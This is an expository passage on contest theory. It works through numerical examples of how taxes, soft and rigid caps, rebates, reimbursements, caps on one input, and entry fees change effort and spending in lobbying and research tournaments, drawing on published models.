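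A 25 percent tax on only the weaker contestant reduces total effort to 30.4, compared with 32 under a uniform tax, and raises the stronger contestant's chance of winning from 83 to 87 percent. A regulator who wanted only to limit effort would therefore do better to tax the weaker contestant than the stronger one, though this would be hard to defend as fair. It would also raise only 1.6 in revenue, compared with 8 under the uniform tax.

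Organizers who want more effort can get it by handicapping the favorite instead of imposing a 200 percent tax. Mealem and Nitzan report in *Contest effort* that the best handicap raises total effort in an all-pay auction to the average of the two valuations, or 120 in the example. The stronger contestant must put in three times its rival's effort to win. Its expected outlay is 90, the same as under the tax, but all of that outlay is effort, compared with one third under the tax.

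The organizer can also tax the prize. Mealem and Nitzan (2014), in *Equity and effectiveness of optimal taxation in contests under an all-pay auction*, assume that the organizer wants as much effort as possible and must balance its budget on average. The best scheme makes the prize equally valuable to both contestants. In the example, the organizer would tax the stronger contestant 60 for winning and pay the weaker one 60 for winning. Both would then value winning at 120, and total effort would again be 120.

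### Fines when the judge has a preference

Neutrality also fails when the judge prefers one side. In the earlier example, where a politician's preference for the weaker lobbyist is worth 10, total spending without a tax or cap is 50. A uniform tax at rate t reduces effort to 40/(1+t) + 10 but raises outlay to 40 + 10(1+t), because the stronger lobbyist also pays tax on the 10 it needs to offset the politician's preference. At 25 percent, effort is 42 and outlay is 52.5. The stronger lobbyist still wins five times in six, unless the tax is so high that it prefers to give up.

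A soft cap can also change the odds. *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) adds the politician's preferences to Kaplan and Wettstein's model. US law at the time set the fine at no less than three times the amount involved. The table uses the paper's formulas with a fine of 3 for each unit above the cap and assumes that the authorities catch every violation.

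| Soft cap, preference for the weaker worth 10 | Total contributions | Total outlay, including fines | Chance that the stronger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 83% |
| 60 | 59 | 62 | 68% |
| 25 | 43 | 73 | 78% |
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 83% |

A cap of 60 affects only the stronger lobbyist. The weaker lobbyist would never give more than 60, but the stronger sometimes has to give as much as 70 to overcome the politician's preference. The fine for exceeding the cap makes these larger contributions more expensive, so the weaker lobbyist competes half the time instead of one time in three, and total contributions rise. Under a much lower cap, both lobbyists sometimes pay fines, so the weaker loses part of this advantage. A cap of zero works like a 300 percent tax and leaves the odds the same as with no cap.

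Pastine and Pastine found that if fines are too small to end contributions, the politician acts against her own preference least often under a binding cap above zero. In the example, that cap is 60, which also raises contributions. A reformer who wanted less money in politics could therefore disagree about this cap with one who wanted money to have less influence.

They suggest measuring the preference as the cost of campaigning to make up for an unpopular decision. This cost varies widely between districts. In 2000, reaching 1 percent of constituents with prime-time television advertising cost $18 in Idaho's second district and $1,875 in New York City. The same cap could therefore increase contributions to politicians in cheap media markets and reduce them elsewhere.

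### When contributions reveal information

A politician can also learn from contributions. *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access* (Cotton 2007) models interest groups that contribute to win a meeting where they can present verifiable evidence. Groups with better evidence contribute more, so the politician can infer the quality of a group's evidence even without meeting the group. A contribution limit makes this inference less reliable, because groups with evidence of different quality may all give the maximum.

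In *Should We Tax or Cap Political Contributions* (Cotton 2008), a politician chooses between selling meetings and selling policy favors. Favors bring in more money, but meetings lead to better policy. A contribution limit makes the politician more likely to sell meetings, but it distorts the information in contributions. A tax can ensure that she sells meetings without this distortion. Constituents therefore do better with a tax than with a limit or no reform, although the politician may prefer a limit.

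This case for a tax is weaker if contributions reflect wealth more than evidence. In Cotton's earlier model, policy can favor rich groups when the politician doesn't know which groups are rich. A contribution limit removes the rich groups' advantage and sometimes benefits citizens, even though it makes the politician less informed.

### Rebates

Paying tax revenue back to the contestants can undo the tax. Consider a lottery contest in which a contestant with valuation V puts in x out of a total effort of X, and the winner receives all the revenue, tX. The contestant's expected profit is

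(x/X)(V + tX) − (1+t)x = Vx/X − x,

which is the same as without the tax. A contestant who pays a quarter of the revenue also has a one-in-four chance of receiving all of it, so on average it gets its tax back. Effort stays at 45, however high the tax.

Splitting the tax revenue equally among the contestants weakens the tax's effect on effort but doesn't eliminate it. With n contestants, another unit of effort costs a contestant t in tax and returns t/n through the rebate. The effective tax rate is therefore t(1−1/n), which is half of t with two contestants and nine tenths of t with ten. In the example, a 25 percent tax reduces effort to 40 with an equal split and to 36 with no rebate.

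Both contestants gain from this arrangement. The stronger's expected profit rises from 101.25 to 102.5 and the weaker's from 3.75 to 7.5. A 200 percent tax halves both efforts, a cut that neither contestant would stick to voluntarily. It also transfers money to the weaker contestant, who pays a quarter of the tax and receives half the revenue. The stronger's profit becomes about 107 and the weaker's about 21, compared with 118 and 9 if both halved their efforts without the tax.

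With two contestants, paying the revenue to the loser preserves the tax's full effect on effort. Each contestant's expected rebate is t times its rival's effort, so it does not depend on the contestant's own effort. With a 25 percent tax, total effort falls to 36 and the contestants keep all the savings.

### Reimbursing the winner or the loser

Some organizers repay contestants' expenses instead of taxing them. *Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) finds that reimbursing the winner of a lottery contest maximizes net total spending, which is effort minus the reimbursement, and that reimbursing the losers minimizes it. With two contestants who both value the prize at 60, total effort is 30 without reimbursement. Full reimbursement of the winner raises effort to 120 and net spending to 60. Full reimbursement of the loser reduces the contestants' net spending to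 20 but raises effort, and therefore the resources the contest uses, to 40.

The source of the money also matters. The table applies Chowdhury and colleagues' formulas to the lottery contest with valuations of 180 and 60.

| Reimbursement | Total effort | Net spending | Chance that the stronger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 | 75% |
| Organizer repays the winner in full | 240 | 90 | 25% |
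| Organizer repays the loser in full | 70 | 38 | 66% |
| Winner repays the loser in full | 45 | 45 | 75% |
| Loser repays 10% of the winner's effort | 50 | 50 | 75% |

When the winner repays the loser, each contestant expects to receive as much as it pays, so nothing changes. If the loser repays the winner instead, effort costs the winner less and total effort rises. In this example, the weaker contestant would take part only if the rate were ten percent or lower.

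The prediction in the second row is fragile. Each contestant bids its rival's valuation, which leaves the rival with zero expected profit whatever it bids. *Sad-Loser contests* (Matros, 2012) found that such contests have several equilibria when the contestants are unequal. In some of these equilibria, one contestant bids so much that the other stays out, then wins and gets all its money back, so net spending is zero.

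Inequality between contestants can also reverse the ranking of the two policies. Chowdhury and colleagues found in simulations that reimbursing the loser produces more net spending than reimbursing the winner when one contestant values the prize many times more than the other.

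## Caps when valuations are private or chance decides the winner

In Che and Gale's model, where a cap can raise total spending, the contestants know each other's valuations and the higher effort always wins. Real lobbyists often have only a rough idea of what a decision is worth to their opponents, and luck plays some part in most contests. If either assumption fails, a cap usually reduces spending. But it can still raise spending when costs rise steeply, inequality is visible or there is a second round of competition.

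### Two contestants with private valuations

Suppose each of two contestants has a valuation between 0 and 180, with every value equally likely, and knows only their own. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* (Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, 2002) analyzes contests of this kind with any number of contestants. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) independently solves the case where each unit of effort costs the same, and its formulas give the figures below.

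Without a cap, contestants with higher valuations bid more, so one with valuation v wins with probability v/180. Bidding as if its valuation were 1 higher would raise that probability by 1/180, which is worth v/180 to the contestant. Bids must therefore rise by v/180 per unit of valuation, or contestants would gain by bidding as if they had a different valuation. The resulting bid is v²/360, so a contestant with a valuation of 60 bids 10, and one with a valuation of 180 bids 90. Contestants don't need to randomize, because a rival who can't see their valuation can't predict their bid. Expected total effort is 60.

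Under a cap of m, contestants with valuations above 2m bid the cap and the rest bid as they would without a cap. With a cap of 45, the threshold is 90. A contestant with a valuation of exactly 90 could bid 22.5 and win half the time, or bid 45 and win three quarters of the time, counting its share of ties. The extra chance of winning is worth 22.5, which equals the increase in its bid.

This cap raises the bids of contestants with valuations between 90 and about 127, and lowers the bids of those above 127. The reductions are larger on average, so expected total effort falls from 60 to 52.5. Any tighter cap reduces it further. Gavious and colleagues proved that if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last, no cap can raise average effort, regardless of the number of contestants.

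When valuations are private, lowering the cap slightly raises the bids of only the few contestants whose valuations are near the threshold for bidding the cap. In Che and Gale's model, the same change can turn all of a contestant's zero bids into bids at the cap.

### Spending on average and in particular contests

A cap that reduces expected spending can still raise spending for some pairs of valuations. Under the cap of 45, two contestants with valuations of 100 and 60 spend a total of 55 instead of about 38, because the contestant who values the prize at 100 raises spending to the cap. Two contestants with valuations of 180 and 60 also spend 55, down from 100.

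Matějka and colleagues argue that legislators should look at average spending, because a lobbying law applies for years to disputes that nobody can foresee. They show that a cap can lower this average even if the lobbyists know each other's valuations and only the government does not, so that each dispute follows Che and Gale's model. If valuations are again spread evenly from 0 to 180, a cap of 25 reduces expected total spending from 50 to about 34, although it raises spending from 40 to 50 when the valuations are 180 and 60.

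Only about one pair in ten spends more under this cap. If the lower valuation is below 50, the cap leaves expected spending unchanged. If both valuations are high, the cap reduces spending sharply. For example, a pair at 180 and 160 would spend about 151 without the cap and 50 with it. Matějka and colleagues proved that tightening the cap always reduces expected spending in this version, but only for two lobbyists with evenly spread valuations.

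Their argument applies better to a general law than to a limit on one contest. A regulator who knows that a dispute is between a rich industry and a much weaker opponent is in the position Che and Gale described.

Matějka and colleagues find that the best cap is zero if all effort is waste. In the example, the prize is worth 120 on average to its winner without a cap, and the contestants spend 60 competing for it. A random draw would lower the prize's average value to 90 but require no spending, leaving society 30 better off. When valuations are private, the proof requires that there be no long tail of very high valuations, where finding the right winner matters most. Matějka and colleagues most doubt their assumption that interest groups bid as single, calculating players, since many groups are poorly organized and suffer from free-riding.

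### When each extra unit of effort costs more

Gavious and colleagues found that a cap can raise average effort if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and there are enough contestants. Suppose that x units of effort cost x²/90, so that 30 units cost 10 and 90 units cost 90. With two contestants whose valuations are private and evenly spread, every binding cap reduces average effort. With ten, a cap at about 40 percent of the highest uncapped effort raises average effort by about 2 percent and reduces the average cost of effort by about 27 percent.

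With ten contestants, only those with valuations near the top of the range have much chance of winning, and competition among them raises their effort to levels where each extra unit costs a lot. A cap removes the most costly units. It also gives contestants with middling valuations a reason to compete, and they add effort at lower levels, where each extra unit still costs little. Total cost falls, but effort per unit of cost rises. If each extra unit of effort cost less than the one before, the same shift would reduce effort per unit of cost.

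Olszewski and Siegel found that the effect can be larger in contests with very many contestants and prizes, whether or not the contestants know each other's valuations. In one of their examples, costs again rise with the square of effort, and a quarter of the contestants win prizes. Any cap between one third and 100 percent of the winners' uncapped effort raises average effort. The cap that raises it most does so by about 15 percent and reduces average cost by a third. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether the aim is to reduce effort or its cost to the contestants.

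*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for an organizer who wants as much effort as possible. Giving prizes strictly to the best performers makes some contestants work harder and others drop out. With rising costs, the effort lost from dropouts exceeds the effort gained from the others. Awarding prizes by lottery can keep more people trying, but only if the organizer can measure performance precisely enough. If measurement is also noisy, effort has so little effect on reward that contestants have little reason to work.

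Olszewski and Siegel show that a soft cap always reduces effort in these large contests, even if contestants face different costs, because it has almost no effect on who wins. The equalizing shift that Che and Gale found between two contestants therefore disappears.

### Contestants who are visibly unequal

So far, contestants' private valuations have come from the same range. Sahuguet's *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* gives them different ranges. Suppose everyone knows the stronger contestant's valuation lies between 0 and 180 and the weaker's between 0 and 60. Without a cap, the highest bid is 45, and expected total effort is about 28.3, of which the weaker contestant contributes 9.

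Sahuguet proved that a cap slightly below the highest bid raises total effort in such contests. In this example, however, the formulas imply that the increase is always less than 0.01 percent. Caps below about 41 reduce total effort, and a cap of 25 reduces it to about 26.4. Even if the weaker contestant's range extended only to 18, the best cap would raise total effort by about 0.15 percent.

An increase this small gives a regulator little reason to worry, but the ranges of possible valuations in Sahuguet's model are wide, and both start at zero. If the contestants knew each other's valuations almost exactly, the increase would presumably be closer to the 50 percent possible in Che and Gale's model.

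One contestant may also know more than the other about a prize that is worth the same to both. *Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information*, by Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, finds that without a cap, the better-informed contestant wins no more often than its rival and exerts the same expected effort, but earns a different payoff. Their paper *Common-value All-pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps* finds that high caps leave expected total effort unchanged, as in Che and Gale's model, and that some lower caps increase it.

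Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 180 or 20, and only one of two contestants knows which. Without a cap, expected total effort is 60. Under a cap of 45, the informed contestant bids 45 if the prize is worth 180 and stays out otherwise. The rival always bids 45, so expected total effort rises to 67.5. If the lower value were 60 instead of 20, no cap would raise total effort.

Einy and colleagues also found that a cap can make better information a disadvantage. In the example, a cap of 15 gives the informed contestant an expected profit of 37.5 and its rival 40. When the prize is worth 20, the informed contestant won't spend 15 for an even chance of winning it, so its rival wins unopposed.

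If both contestants have imperfect information about the prize, a cap can also change what they learn from winning. In *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions*, Chen (2019) separates three effects. A cap gives a contestant with good news about the prize less scope to outbid its rival, which discourages effort. But it reduces the winner's curse, the danger that a contestant wins only because its rival had worse news, and this encourages effort. The third effect arises because a contestant can infer something about its rival's news from its own, and it discourages effort when the cap is relatively low and encourages it when the cap is relatively high.

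### Two rounds of competition

A cap in one round can also affect effort in another. In *Caps in Sequential Contests*, Megidish and Sela (2010) consider two contestants who know each other's valuations and compete for two identical prizes, one after the other. Neither contestant values winning a second prize more than winning a first.

Suppose the stronger contestant values a first prize at 180 and a second at 60, while the weaker contestant values them at 120 and 30. The loser of the first round becomes the favorite in the second because it has no prize yet and its rival has one. Winning the first round is therefore worth only 30 to the stronger contestant and 60 to the weaker.

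Without caps, expected total effort over both rounds is about 47. A cap of 15 in the first round alone raises it to about 61. First-round effort rises from 22.5 to 30. The stronger contestant also wins that round more often, which makes the second round closer and raises effort there too.

Caps of 37.5 in the first round and 15 in the second raise the total to 105. The second-round cap gives each contestant an even chance in that round, regardless of who won the first, so losing the first round no longer brings an advantage. Winning the first round becomes worth 120 to the stronger contestant and 75 to the weaker, and both compete harder.

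Megidish and Sela proved that a suitable first-round cap raises total effort whenever winning that round is worth different amounts to the two contestants. A cap in the second round alone can raise or lower total effort, since it may reduce effort in the first. A regulator who looked only at spending in the capped round could miss much of the cap's effect.

### When chance decides the winner

Fang solved the lottery contest for any number of unequal lobbyists and found that neither a cap nor excluding the strongest lobbyist can raise total spending. Both can raise it in an all-pay auction.

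Under a cap of 20, the stronger contestant in the running example puts in 20. The weaker contestant's best reply to an effort of x is √(60x) − x, so it raises its effort from 11.25 to about 14.6. Total effort falls from 45 to about 34.6.

The weaker contestant responds as in Che and Gale's model, but only partly. Klunover and Morgan (2019), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, cite an earlier result that a contestant behind its rival exerts more effort as the rival's effort falls toward its own. At first, the weaker contestant adds about a third of a unit for each unit the stronger cuts. When the stronger contestant's effort has fallen to 20, the weaker adds only about an eighth. Once the cap falls to 15, both contestants exert effort equal to the cap, and tightening it further reduces both efforts.

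Noise removes the perverse effect because matching a rival at the cap no longer brings a sudden gain in the chance of winning. In the lottery, each extra unit of effort improves the weaker contestant's odds only slightly, and that contestant was already competing before the cap.

But the cap also lowers the stronger contestant's chance of winning from 75 to 58 percent, which reduces the average value of the prize to its winner from 150 to about 129. That loss is twice the saving in effort. A uniform tax of 30 percent would reduce effort by the same amount without changing the odds.

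| Lottery contest, valuations 180 and 60 | No cap | Cap of 20 | Cap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger's effort | 33.75 | 20 | 15 |
| Weaker's effort | 11.25 | 14.6 | 15 |
| Total effort | 45 | 34.6 | 30 |
| Stronger's expected profit | 101.25 | 83.9 | 75 |
| Weaker's expected profit | 3.75 | 10.7 | 15 |

Fu and colleagues advise against any cap in noisy contests if the organizer wants as much effort as possible. They also found that a soft cap is always better for the organizer than a rigid one. Their online appendix describes a trade-off between higher costs, which discourage effort, and closer competition, which encourages it. A soft cap can be worthwhile if the organizer also values tax revenue. In the running example, it is better than no cap if the organizer values a unit of revenue more than half as much as a unit of effort. The case for leveling the field is weaker when there are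 two or more strong contestants, because they already push each other to work harder.

Even in a lottery, effort responds smoothly only if contestants can adjust it in small steps. Klunover and Morgan give the example of a military operation where the choice is to send an aircraft carrier or nothing. If two contestants both value the prize at 60 and the smallest useful effort is just above 30, neither competes. If it is just below 30, both compete, and together they spend almost the full value of the prize. A rule that slightly changes this minimum could therefore change spending a lot.

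| Setting | Key assumption | Effect of a rigid cap on total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, known valuations (Che and Gale) | Clearly unequal; highest effort wins | Can rise by up to half in the running example |
| Private valuations from the same range (Gavious and colleagues) | Each extra unit costs no more than the last | Falls |
| Same, with rising costs (Gavious and colleagues) | Enough contestants | Can rise |
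| Government does not know the valuations (Matějka and colleagues) | Valuations drawn from the same range | Falls on average, rises for some pairs |
| Private valuations from different ranges (Sahuguet) | Valuations evenly spread | Can rise, but very slightly in the example |
| Common prize (Einy and colleagues) | One contestant is better informed | Can rise |
| Two rounds (Megidish and Sela) | Known valuations, two identical prizes | Can rise with a first-round cap alone |
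| Very many contestants (Olszewski and Siegel) | Depends on costs | Falls with constant costs, can rise with rising costs |
| Lottery contest (Fang) | Chance of winning equals share of effort | Does not rise |

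## Capping one input when contestants have several

A contestant can obey a cap but find another, perhaps less effective, way to spend. Kaplan and Wettstein give the example of the University of Oregon, which once followed the strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. Football teams have used signing bonuses to get around salary caps, and an AI developer short of training compute can look for better algorithms.

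The caps discussed so far limit effort itself, but many real rules limit only one of the inputs that produce it. Contestants can then use more of the other inputs instead, so the cap's effect depends on how easily they can substitute them.

### The cost of a score

Suppose contestants combine money, m, and labor, e, into a score w(m, e), and the higher score wins. The score plays the part that effort played in earlier sections. If c(m, e) is the cost of the two inputs, the lowest cost of reaching a score of x is

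c(x) = min c(m, e), subject to w(m, e) = x.

A cap of M on money adds a second condition:

c̄(x) = min c(m, e), subject to w(m, e) = x and m ≤ M.

The cap only removes options, so the minimum cost of reaching a score with it, c̄(x), is never below the minimum cost without it, c(x). The two are equal for low scores, which need less money than the cap allows. For higher scores, contestants have to use more labor than they would like, which raises the cost. As long as labor can replace some money, the cost rises without a jump.

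A cap on money is therefore a soft cap on the score. If both contestants face the same costs, Kaplan and Wettstein's neutrality theorem implies that scores fall while expected outlays and the odds of winning stay the same. Contestants spend the whole outlay on inputs, whereas a fine would take part of it.

### Easy and hard substitution

In the running example, let money and labor each cost 1 per unit, and let the score be

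w(m, e) = 2(½m^ρ + ½e^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

This is a constant-elasticity production function. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily contestants switch inputs. If the relative price of money rises by 1 percent, they reduce their ratio of money to labor by about σ percent. Without a cap, each unit of score costs 1, half of it money and half labor, so the contest is the familiar all-pay auction with total spending of 40.

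Suppose a cap limits each contestant to 12.5 of money, the amount that goes into a score of 25. With easy substitution (σ = 2), the score is ½(√m + √e)², and with hard substitution (σ = ½), it is 4me/(m + e). Without the cap, a score of 40 takes 20 of money and 20 of labor. With only 12.5 of money, it takes 29.3 of labor if substitution is easy and 50 if it is hard. The total cost rises from 40 to 41.8 in the first case and to 62.5 in the second, which is more than the weaker contestant would ever spend.

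| All-pay auction, valuations 180 and 60 | No cap | Money cap of 12.5, easy substitution | Money cap of 12.5, hard substitution | Money cap of 12.5, no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected score | 40 | 38.3 | 33.7 | 50 |
| Total money | 20 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 25 |
| Total labor | 20 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 25 |
| Total cost | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Highest score | 60 | 54.4 | 39.6 | 25 |
| Chance that the stronger wins | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

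The cap moves 6.8 of spending from money to labor whether substitution is easy or hard. Contestants choose the same total outlays as before, use money up to the cap and put the rest into labor. A regulator who only wants to reduce the money spent in this contest can therefore ignore the elasticity of substitution, as long as it isn't zero. A regulator who wants lower scores needs to know it, because the cap lowers the total score by 1.7 when substitution is easy and by 6.3 when it is hard.

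If no substitution is possible, σ is zero and the score becomes twice the smaller of the two inputs. Labor beyond 12.5 adds nothing to the score, so the money cap works as a rigid cap of 25 on the score. As in Che and Gale's original model, both contestants always reach the cap. The money cap raises total spending on money from 20 to 25.

The results change abruptly when σ reaches zero. As σ falls toward zero, the total score approaches 26.4 and total cost stays at 40. At σ = 0.1, no amount of labor can raise a contestant's score above about 27, but the stronger contestant can still outscore the weaker one between 25 and 27. If the judge treated all scores in that range as ties, the cap would be rigid again. So when the inputs are poor substitutes, the outcome can depend on how finely the judge distinguishes between scores.

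### When one contestant relies more on the capped input

Che and Gale showed that when two lobbyists have different costs, a cap on money can raise their total cost by constraining only the better fundraiser.

Suppose winning is worth 180 to both lobbyists. A unit of labor costs each of them 1, but a unit of money costs the stronger lobbyist 1 and the weaker 3. With easy substitution, a unit of score costs the stronger 1 and the weaker 1.5, so the weaker will never score above 120. Because both value the prize equally, Che and Gale's formula gives a total expected cost of 120, which is the stronger lobbyist's cost of matching the weaker's highest score.

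To reach a score of 120, the weaker lobbyist uses 15 of money and the stronger uses 60. A cap of 15 on money leaves the weaker lobbyist's costs unchanged, but the stronger would have to replace 45 of money with 75 of labor, raising its cost of reaching that score to 150. Total expected cost also rises to 150. The weaker lobbyist's chance of winning rises from 33 to 45 percent, and the stronger's expected profit falls from 60 to 30.

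Any cap between 15 and 60 raises total cost in this example. Che and Gale think a tighter cap would often also raise it, because it would still constrain the better fundraiser more.

### Several activities in a contest with luck

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008), in *Multi-activity contests*, study the same problem when the winner depends partly on chance. Contestants compete in several activities, such as improving a product and lobbying the officials who buy it. A contestant's score is the product of its efforts in all the activities, each raised to a power α_k that measures how much activity k matters. Its chance of winning is its share of all contestants' combined score.

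They derive this form from a list of assumptions. The most restrictive is that multiplying both contestants' efforts in one activity by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. This assumption implies an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between the cases of easy and hard substitution above.

The prize is worth v to both contestants, but their costs differ. Let α be the sum of the powers, and let Θ be the product over all activities of (c₁ₖ/c₂ₖ)^α_k, where c₁ₖ and c₂ₖ are the two contestants' unit costs. Total spending is then

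2αvΘ/(1+Θ)².

Spending is highest when Θ = 1, which means that the contestants are equally strong overall.

Arbatskaya and Mialon analyze a cap so tight that both contestants put the same token amount into the restricted activity, and that amount cancels out of the odds. This lowers α, so effort has less influence on who wins and contestants spend less. The all-pay auction had no such effect, since the higher score always won. The cap also moves Θ closer to 1 or further from it, depending on who was better at the restricted activity. If the cap makes the contest more equal, the change in Θ raises spending.

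In the following example, the prize is worth 180 to both contestants, and money and labor are each raised to the power of one half. One contestant pays 1 per unit of labor and the other pays 3. The first four rows differ only in the price of money. The last row applies at all four prices, because the price of money no longer matters under a tight cap.

| Cost of money to the contestant with cheaper labor | Total cost | Part spent on labor | Profit of the contestant with cheaper labor | Profit of its rival |
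|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times its rival's | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Same as its rival's | 83.5 | 41.8 | 72.3 | 24.1 |
| One third of its rival's | 67.5 | 33.8 | 101.3 | 11.3 |
| One twenty-seventh of its rival's | 32.4 | 16.2 | 145.8 | 1.8 |
| Any of these, with a tight cap on money | 41.8 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45 |

The cap reduces total cost in the first three cases and raises it in the fourth, where one side's advantage in money was so large that the other had nearly given up. Removing that advantage makes the contest competitive again. In this example, a cap raises total cost only if the contestant with cheaper labor gets money at less than about 1/14 of its rival's price, or if the rival gets money at less than about 1/125 of that contestant's price.

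Spending on labor follows a simpler rule, which Arbatskaya and Mialon prove in general. Restricting one activity raises effort in the others if it makes the contest more equal, and lowers it if it makes the contest less equal. In the first row, one contestant's low cost of money had made up for its high cost of labor. Capping money removes that compensation, so the contest becomes less equal and labor falls from 45 to 41.8.

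### Who gains, and who would cheat

Both contestants gain from a tight cap if neither is much better than the other at the restricted activity. In the example, the contestant with cheaper labor gains unless its money is also more than about 2.2 times cheaper than its rival's. The rival gains unless its money is more than three times cheaper than the first contestant's.

Even then, a voluntary agreement may not last. A contestant that pays 1 per unit of money would profit from exceeding any agreed limit below about 20.9 if its rival kept to it. Arbatskaya and Mialon find that the temptation to exceed the limit grows with the value of the prize and the importance of the restricted activity, and is strongest when the contest is otherwise close.

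Arbatskaya and Mialon apply their results to firms that win government business partly through efficiency and partly through lobbying. If the more efficient firm is also somewhat better at lobbying, a ban on lobbying reduces total spending and makes the firms work harder on efficiency. But officials who benefit from being lobbied have little reason to impose a ban, and the better lobbyist may refuse to agree to one. Arbatskaya and Mialon suggest that the courts may be the only body able to enforce it.

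Timing can also reduce spending. In Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012), *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests*, contestants first choose their effort in long-run activities, observe each other's choices and then choose effort in short-run ones. They always spend less in total than if they chose everything at once. An organizer might therefore get some of the benefit of a cap by making early investments visible.

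### Activities that add up

If efforts are multiplied together, a contestant who neglects one activity entirely can't win. Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, objects that this becomes less realistic as the number of activities grows. A presidential campaign, for example, can succeed without negative advertising or without volunteers knocking on doors. Hausken finds that when efforts are added instead, having more activities tends to reduce total spending, because contestants can choose the cheapest combination.

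In one of Hausken's examples, two identical contestants compete for a prize worth 10 to each of them. Each unit spent on the first of two activities adds 1 to a contestant's score, while spending on the second adds the square root of the amount spent. Each contestant spends 2 on the first activity and 0.25 on the second, for a total of 4.5 between them. If a regulator bans the second activity, they reach the same scores using only the first, and total spending rises to 5. This is because each contestant had gained 0.5 of their score of 2.5 by spending 0.25 on the banned activity, and must spend 0.5 on the first activity to replace it.

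Banning the first activity has the opposite effect. Total spending is then only 2.5, because extra spending on the second activity soon adds very little. Both contestants would be better off under this ban, but neither would give up the first activity unilaterally.

Epstein and Hefeker (2003), in *Lobbying contests with alternative instruments*, find that a second instrument strengthens the contestant with more at stake and lowers total spending if the contestants' stakes are unequal enough. Banning the second instrument in their model therefore helps the contestant with less at stake but can raise total spending.

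### Predicting the effect of a cap

Hausken's objection suggests asking whether a contestant could still win with none of the capped input. If so, a model in which efforts add up is probably the better guide. If not, the regulator needs to know how far other inputs can make up for a shortage of the capped one. Past spending may not reveal this, since contestants in the two-input example split their budgets equally between money and labor before the cap, whatever the elasticity.

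The regulator also has to compare the contestants on each input, including those it does not plan to restrict, because a single ranking can hide their differences. In the first row of the multi-activity table, the contestants look perfectly matched because their strengths offset each other, but a cap on money would make them unequal.

Whether a cap reduces harm also depends on how much harm each input does. Kaplan and Wettstein note that athletes would prefer cash to a new gym, but that the gym may be better for everyone else. In the all-pay example with equal costs, contestants replace each unit of money saved with a unit of labor. The cap therefore reduces the harm from spending only if a unit of labor does less harm than a unit of money.

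A cap can be harder to justify if it makes a lopsided contest more competitive. In the multi-activity example where one contestant's money is 27 times cheaper, the cap reduces spending on money by 16.2 but increases spending on labor by about 25.6. Money would have to do at least 1.6 times as much harm per unit as labor for the cap to reduce total harm. If the labor improves the product, however, the increase is a benefit.

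## Entry fees and auctioned places in research tournaments

A cap limits how much effort a contestant can make, and a tax raises the cost of each unit of effort. An entry fee does neither, so it can reduce spending only by changing who takes part.

### A small fee with large effects

Suppose the contestants in the running example first decide whether to pay a fee, then see who has paid, and then choose their effort. In the all-pay auction, the weaker contestant expects no profit from competing, so even a fee of 1 keeps it out. The stronger contestant can then win with very little effort, so total effort falls from 40 to almost zero. The prize always goes to the contestant who values it at 180, whose profit rises from 120 to about 179. If all effort is waste, no cap or uniform tax described so far does as well.

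This collapse depends on the contestants seeing who has entered. If they can't see this, the stronger contestant can't rely on a token effort, because the weaker one could enter and outbid it. Under a fee of 6, the stronger always enters but makes no effort one time in ten, and the weaker enters three times in ten instead of one in three. Total effort falls only to 32.4. With a fee of f, total effort is 40(1 − f/60)², so halving it would take a fee of about 18. An organizer who wants a small fee to end the spending should therefore publish the list of entrants before the contest starts.

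In the lottery contest, a fee changes neither contestant's effort unless it exceeds the weaker contestant's expected profit of 3.75. That profit depends on why the contestant is weaker. If winning were worth 180 to both and the weaker contestant instead paid 3 for each unit of effort, it would expect a profit of 11.25 and would still enter at a fee of 5.

With equal contestants, a fee works in steps. The table shows lottery contests in which every entrant values the prize at 60.

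| Number of entrants | Total effort | Each entrant's expected profit before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 45 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.6 |

If ten contestants are interested, a fee of 7 makes entry profitable for only two and cuts total effort from 54 to 30. Doubling the fee to 14 raises more revenue but does not reduce effort further. At 16, only one contestant can profitably enter. The table assumes that the contestants can settle who enters, but equal contestants may have no way to do so.

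### Taylor's research tournament

Much of the theory of entry fees concerns sponsors who want research without overpaying for it. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) starts from the problem that research is hard to buy under an ordinary contract, because the sponsor can't observe how hard a firm works and a court can't verify how good the result is. A fixed prize for the best innovation avoids both problems.

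In the model, each firm can pay a fixed cost in every period to draw one innovation at random. It submits its best draw at the deadline. As Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) describe in *Acquisition Reform*, Taylor proved that a firm's optimal strategy is to keep drawing until it has an innovation worth at least some threshold z, and then stop.

Suppose the prize is 60, each draw costs 1, there is no deadline, and each of m firms draws until its innovation is worth more than z. A firm whose innovation is worth exactly z will lose if it stops, because its rivals will all eventually exceed z. If it draws again, it has a probability q of exceeding z, and then a 1/m chance of winning. The expected gain from that draw equals its cost when 60q/m = 1, so q = m/60. With two firms, each draws until its innovation is in the best thirtieth of possible innovations, which takes 30 draws on average.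 With six firms, each stops once it reaches the best tenth, which takes 10 draws on average.

Both tournaments cost the firms 60 in total, but the one with two firms produces a better innovation. On average, about 1.1 percent of possible innovations would beat its winner, compared with 1.4 percent in the tournament with six firms. Taylor found that open entry is not the best design, because each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants grows.

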